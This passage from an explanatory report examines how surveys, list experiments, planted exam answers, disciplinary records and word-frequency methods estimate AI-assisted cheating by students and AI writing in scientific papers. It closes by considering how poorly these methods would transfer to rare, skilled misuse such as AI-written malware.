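| Planted exam answers | University of Reading | 2023 | AI-written answers that markers flagged | 6% of planted answers |
| Direct survey, UK | Goodman | Late 2025 | Any use of AI to help with assessed work | 94% of students |
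| Same survey | The Decoder | Late 2025 | AI text put directly into assessed work | 12% of students |
| Direct survey, seven UK universities | Times Higher Education | Published 2026 | Using AI mostly or always when knowingly breaking a ban | 5.2% of habitual users |
| Indirect survey, US | Kapoor | Spring 2024 | Using AI to cheat | At least 9% of AI users |
| Question about peers, US | University of Chicago | Published 2026 | Any use of AI | 60% for themselves, 90% for peers |
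| Direct question, Vietnam | Nguyen and Goto | May 2023 | Using ChatGPT to cheat | 9.6% of students |
| List experiment, Vietnam | Nguyen and Goto | May 2023 | Using ChatGPT to cheat | 23.7% of students |

The figures from before 2025 are out of date, because students now use AI far more and the models write better. Chirikov said his own survey feels like it's "from a past life already". The Reading result is a detection rate, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

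### What the definitions explain

Definitions account for most of the spread. HEPI's 94% and 12% come from the same survey, and the gap of 82 percentage points could exist even if every student answered truthfully. The most common uses were having concepts explained (61%), summarising articles (49%) and generating research ideas (40%), which many courses permit. Even the 12% isn't a misuse rate, because some courses accept AI-generated text if the student declares it, and a student can also break the rules without pasting anything in, for example by rewording a chatbot's answer.

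The trend also depends on the definition. Between the surveys of late 2023 and late 2025, the share of students using AI for assessed work rose from 53% to 94%, less than doubling. The share putting AI text directly into that work quadrupled, from 3% to 12%.

The survey of seven UK universities found much less use than HEPI did, with 32% of students saying they didn't use AI for their studies at all. Of those who did, 67% said they wouldn't use it for an assessment if told not to. The other third, about 22% of all respondents, didn't rule it out. But the habitual users who admitted to breaking a ban most or all of the time can't have been more than about 3.5% of all respondents, so the two measures of forbidden use differ about sixfold.

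Chirikov's study also gives several different cheating rates. About two-thirds of the students used generative AI, and 9% of those users cheated, which is about 6% of all students. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. OECD's *Widespread AI-Assisted Cheating Among University Students in the US* (2026), an entry in its automated incident monitor, leads with the rate for daily users. The monitor counts the whole study as one event, although the study implies that thousands of students cheated among its respondents alone.

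Regular use has since become much more common. The EDU Ledger's *Lumina Foundation-Gallup Survey Examines AI Use Among College Students* reports that more than half of nearly 3,800 American students used AI in their coursework at least weekly in autumn 2025. *Research paper*, by the blogger levon003 (2026), reports 84% weekly use at one American university in spring 2026. Applying the 26% to today's daily users would assume that they cheat as readily as the daily users of 2024 did. Chirikov doesn't know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

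People often treat AI use as if it were misuse. *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (2025) discusses under the heading of misuse a 2024 survey in which 46.9% of students used AI in coursework, 39% used it to answer exam or quiz questions, and 7% had it write whole assignments. The first figure could include much permitted help. The Cheat Sheet's *Research*, a newsletter article, started from an average of 39% across about a dozen surveys of AI use in academic work. It suggested that cheating with AI might be nearly universal, because the Vietnamese list experiment had found nearly three times as much cheating as students admitted. That multiplier doesn't apply to the surveys' average, which included use that teachers knew about and that students have much less reason to hide.

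### What students hide

Nguyen and Goto's study is the best test of concealment here, because both of its estimates come from the same university in the same four days and use the same definition of cheating. The 457 students whose list contained only harmless statements gave an average count of 1.821. The 467 whose list also mentioned having cheated with ChatGPT gave an average of 2.058, and the difference implies that 23.7% had cheated. When Nguyen and Goto then asked the first group directly, 9.6% admitted cheating. The list experiment's estimate is about two and a half times as high.

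The multiplier is very uncertain. The margin of error on the 23.7% is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could be barely above the rate students admitted or nearly four times that rate. The results for smaller groups are even noisier. Among women in their first two years, the published figures imply that about −10% had cheated.

Nguyen and Goto also asked students about plans to cheat in future. The two methods agreed on this question, with 22.5% admitting such plans when asked directly and a list experiment giving an estimate of 21.6%. Students may have hidden past cheating but not future plans because a university can punish only what they have already done. The agreement is also some evidence that careless answers didn't create the gap for past cheating, since they would have inflated both list estimates.

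The 30-point gap at Chicago is harder to interpret. Kale and colleagues reasoned that every respondent is also somebody's peer, so if everyone is accurate, answers about students' own use and about their peers' use should have the same average. They suspected that shame made students underreport their own use. In a follow-up survey that asked 98 students to explain the gap, some associated admitting AI use with laziness or being unable to do the work alone. Their answers make concealment plausible but don't measure how much of the gap is due to it.

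The Hechinger Report gives the opposite explanation, that students overestimate their peers' AI use, as they often do with heavy drinking. They notice ChatGPT on other people's screens and conclude that everyone uses it. The wording could also matter, because the Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that the average student uses AI. If 60% of students use it, every student could correctly say that the average student does. The study also asked about any AI use, so the gap isn't an estimate of hidden cheating. Still, the gap is a good reason to distrust small differences between surveys. *Underreporting of AI use*, by Kale and colleagues, notes that self-reported estimates of AI use can differ by up to 40 points in the same setting.

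### What universities fail to prove

Disciplinary records miss far more cheating than surveys do. UK universities proved AI cheating by about 0.5% of students in 2023–24, whereas about 6% of American students surveyed that spring reported it. The countries differ, and the survey may cover a longer period, but both figures exclude permitted use, so most of the twelvefold gap is probably cheating that universities never proved.

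The Reading experiment helps explain why. Markers flagged only two of the 33 planted answers and mentioned AI for only one of them. On average, the planted answers scored about half a grade band higher than real students' answers.

Dividing the 0.51% of students with proven cases by the 6% detection rate gives a cheating rate of about 8%, which is close to the survey results, mostly by luck. So few answers were planted that the detection rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 20%, which puts the cheating rate anywhere from 2.5% to about 70%.

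The units don't match either, because the detection rate is for one piece of work and the proven cases cover a student's whole year. If markers flag 6% of AI-written work, a student who hands in ten such pieces in a year has a 46% chance of at least one flag, and the estimate falls to about 1%. But if universities can prove only a quarter of the cases that markers flag, it rises again to more than 4%.

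Trends in proven cases are no easier to interpret. Proven AI cases rose from 1.6 per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 the next year, and The Guardian's early figures pointed to about 7.5 for 2024–25. Proven plagiarism was on course to fall from 15.2 per 1,000 in 2023–24 to about 8.5 a year later. The combined rate of proven cases was therefore set to fall from 20.3 per 1,000 to about 16, even as AI made cheating easier. One likely reason is that markers can trace copied text to a source but can't do the same for AI-written text. Chirikov told Kapoor that evidence of plagiarism is easier to collect.

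Detection has changed again since then. Times Higher Education's *More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount* (2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their contracts with Turnitin. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026) reports that England's university regulator considers AI detectors too unreliable for disciplinary use. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) examined the procedures of 140 universities and found that they increasingly rely on students' declarations, oral examinations and admissions.

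These changes could make proven cases fall even if cheating keeps rising. Durham's departments have referred no AI cases to the university's Senate Discipline Committee since 2023/24 (Tobias, 2026, *No AI-related misconduct referrals since 2023/24*). This is unlikely to mean that Durham's students don't cheat with AI. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) found that almost all the students surveyed frequently faced assessments vulnerable to such cheating.

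A random audit of essays would not rely on suspicion, but it would need someone who can recognise misuse, and the Reading markers mostly couldn't. A university could instead choose essays at random and question the students about them. If it interviewed 200 students and 10% couldn't explain their own work, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. Some honest students would do badly out of nerves, and some cheats would study the chatbot's essay beforehand, so the university would still have to estimate the interview's error rates.

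### Scientific papers that declare AI use

Most AI writing help in scientific papers is within the rules. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) describes a study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University. Nearly all of the 5,114 journals they surveyed allowed AI for writing and editing, but 70% had clear rules on disclosing it. An author can therefore break the rules by not disclosing a permitted use of AI, as well as by having it invent results.

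He and Bu found that only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, or about 0.1%, declared any use of AI writing tools. The share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, though authors may have become more willing to declare AI use as well as more likely to use it. Authors were no more likely to declare AI use in journals that required a statement.

For every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use, one declared it. That ratio implies that about 4% of the papers used AI if it holds for the whole period, or about 17% if it describes early 2025. Both figures depend on how well the statistical method detects AI-written text.

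### Estimating AI writing from word frequencies

Researchers can estimate how common AI writing is in a large collection of papers without deciding which papers contain it. Suppose a certain adjective appears in 4% of abstracts written by people and 14% of those written by a chatbot. It now appears in 6% of new abstracts. If *α* is the share of new abstracts written by AI, then

6% = (1 − α) × 4% + α × 14%

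and α is 20%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a word as the detector. The word's detection rate is 14% and its false positive rate is 4%.

The false positive rate comes from papers written before ChatGPT. People wrote practically all of them, so nearly every apparent sign of AI in a 2021 paper is a false alarm. It would be unfair to use the method to accuse an author, because in the example AI wrote fewer than half of the abstracts that contain the adjective.

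Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) combined many words in this way. They measured how often different adjectives appear in human writing and in comparable text from a language model. For each text *x*, they could then calculate *P(x)*, the probability of its adjectives if a person wrote it, and *Q(x)*, the probability if AI did. A computer looks for the share that best explains the whole collection:

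**choose α to maximise the sum, over all texts, of log((1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x))**

The method's error was below 2.4 percentage points in tests on mixtures with a known share of AI text. By its estimate, AI had substantially modified up to 17.5% of the text in computer science abstracts by early 2024.

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They predicted from earlier years how often each word would appear in 2024, then looked for words that appeared far more often, such as "delves". This method needs no examples of AI writing. Epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a pandemic the same way.

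If the adjective in the example was expected to appear in 4% of abstracts but appeared in 6%, AI put it into at least 2% of them. This is a minimum because many AI-written abstracts don't contain the word. By combining many words, Kobak and colleagues raised the minimum to 13.5% of all abstracts in 2024, and to about 40% in some groups of papers.

Both methods become less reliable as people change how they write. Writers who know that "delves" looks suspicious can delete it, which lowers the estimate. Others may pick up words that chatbots overuse from their reading, which raises the estimate and could make even Kobak's minimum too high.

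### The correction applied to new papers

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used old papers to correct estimates for new ones. They examined a decision by arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing a rise in AI-generated content.

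They first ran Liang's method on the titles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2020–2022. It classified 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers as AI-generated, although almost none could have been. If the method classified 30% of a new set of papers as AI-generated and missed no AI writing, the corrected figure would be only about 19% for review papers and about 29% for other papers.

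Elazar and Antoniak also used Pangram, a commercial detector that classifies each paper separately and flagged none of the older ones. These are the two methods' estimates for computer science:

| | Reviews, 2023 | Reviews, 2025 | Other papers, 2023 | Other papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang's method, corrected | 12.9% | 28.2% | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

The methods agree that AI writing increased and was more common in reviews, but they disagree about how fast it grew. In reviews, its share roughly doubled by Liang's method and grew almost sixfold by Pangram's. Elazar and Antoniak warn that Liang's method may be sensitive to which model wrote a text and to later editing by the author. If newer chatbots tend to use different adjectives, Liang's method would underestimate the growth. The correction also assumes that the false positive rate has stayed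 the same since 2022.

An AI-written abstract doesn't mean that AI wrote the whole paper. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 57.9% of them. On this stricter test, the 2025 figures were 26% for reviews and 16% for other papers. These figures may be too low, because the abstract check would have missed papers with human-written abstracts and AI-written contents.

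Reviews had a higher rate of AI-generated papers, but other kinds of papers were so much more common that almost six times as many of them were AI-generated. Elazar and Antoniak therefore doubted that banning reviews would save the moderators much work. They could study only papers that arXiv had posted, not those its moderators had rejected, so the share of AI writing among all submissions was probably higher.

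None of these percentages is a rate of misuse, because the software can't distinguish an invented study from a real one whose author had a chatbot polish the English. To estimate misuse, someone would have to take a random sample of papers and check what each journal required, what the authors declared and whether the research was genuine.

### Why this transfers poorly to rare, skilled misuse

On this evidence, disciplinary records are a very poor guide to how many students cheat, and software flags are a poor guide to how many break the rules. Reading's seeded test was large enough to show that markers miss most AI-written answers, but too small to estimate the total from proven cases. Surveys work best when the questions are about a specific forbidden act. The list experiment suggests that direct questions miss a good deal of cheating, but it doesn't give a precise figure, and the question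 about peers can't separate concealment from misjudgement. Word frequencies give the best estimates of how much AI text there is, but they don't measure misuse.

These methods work as well as they do partly because AI writing is common. An error of two percentage points matters little if the true share is 20%, but it is 200 times the true rate if one user in 10,000 uses AI to write malware. At that rate, a list experiment with a 13-point margin of error would be useless, and so would an estimate that relies on a false positive rate that might have drifted by a tenth of a point since 2022.

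Universities and journals also hold nearly everything that people submit to them, from both honest and dishonest authors. Security companies can compare new malware with old, but they have only the malware that somebody caught. If they estimated from word frequencies or coding habits that AI had written 30% of the new samples, that figure would apply only to caught malware. Attackers who use AI well may be harder to catch, in which case the share among all malware would be higher.

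The comparison is weaker still because some people who misuse AI are better at avoiding detection than most students. The Reading researchers had GPT-4 write whole answers, and most students have little practice at deceiving investigators. A state hacking group can keep rewriting its malware until security software misses it, as the Russian group described earlier did. Universities seem to miss about twelve cases of cheating for every one they catch, but that isn't evidence that an AI provider misses malware at the same rate.

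The methods should transfer better to misuse that is common and crude. An email provider that kept scam messages from 2021 could compare their wording with that of this year's scams and estimate what share AI now writes. It could improve the estimate by randomly sampling all incoming mail, so that the sample could include scams its filters missed.
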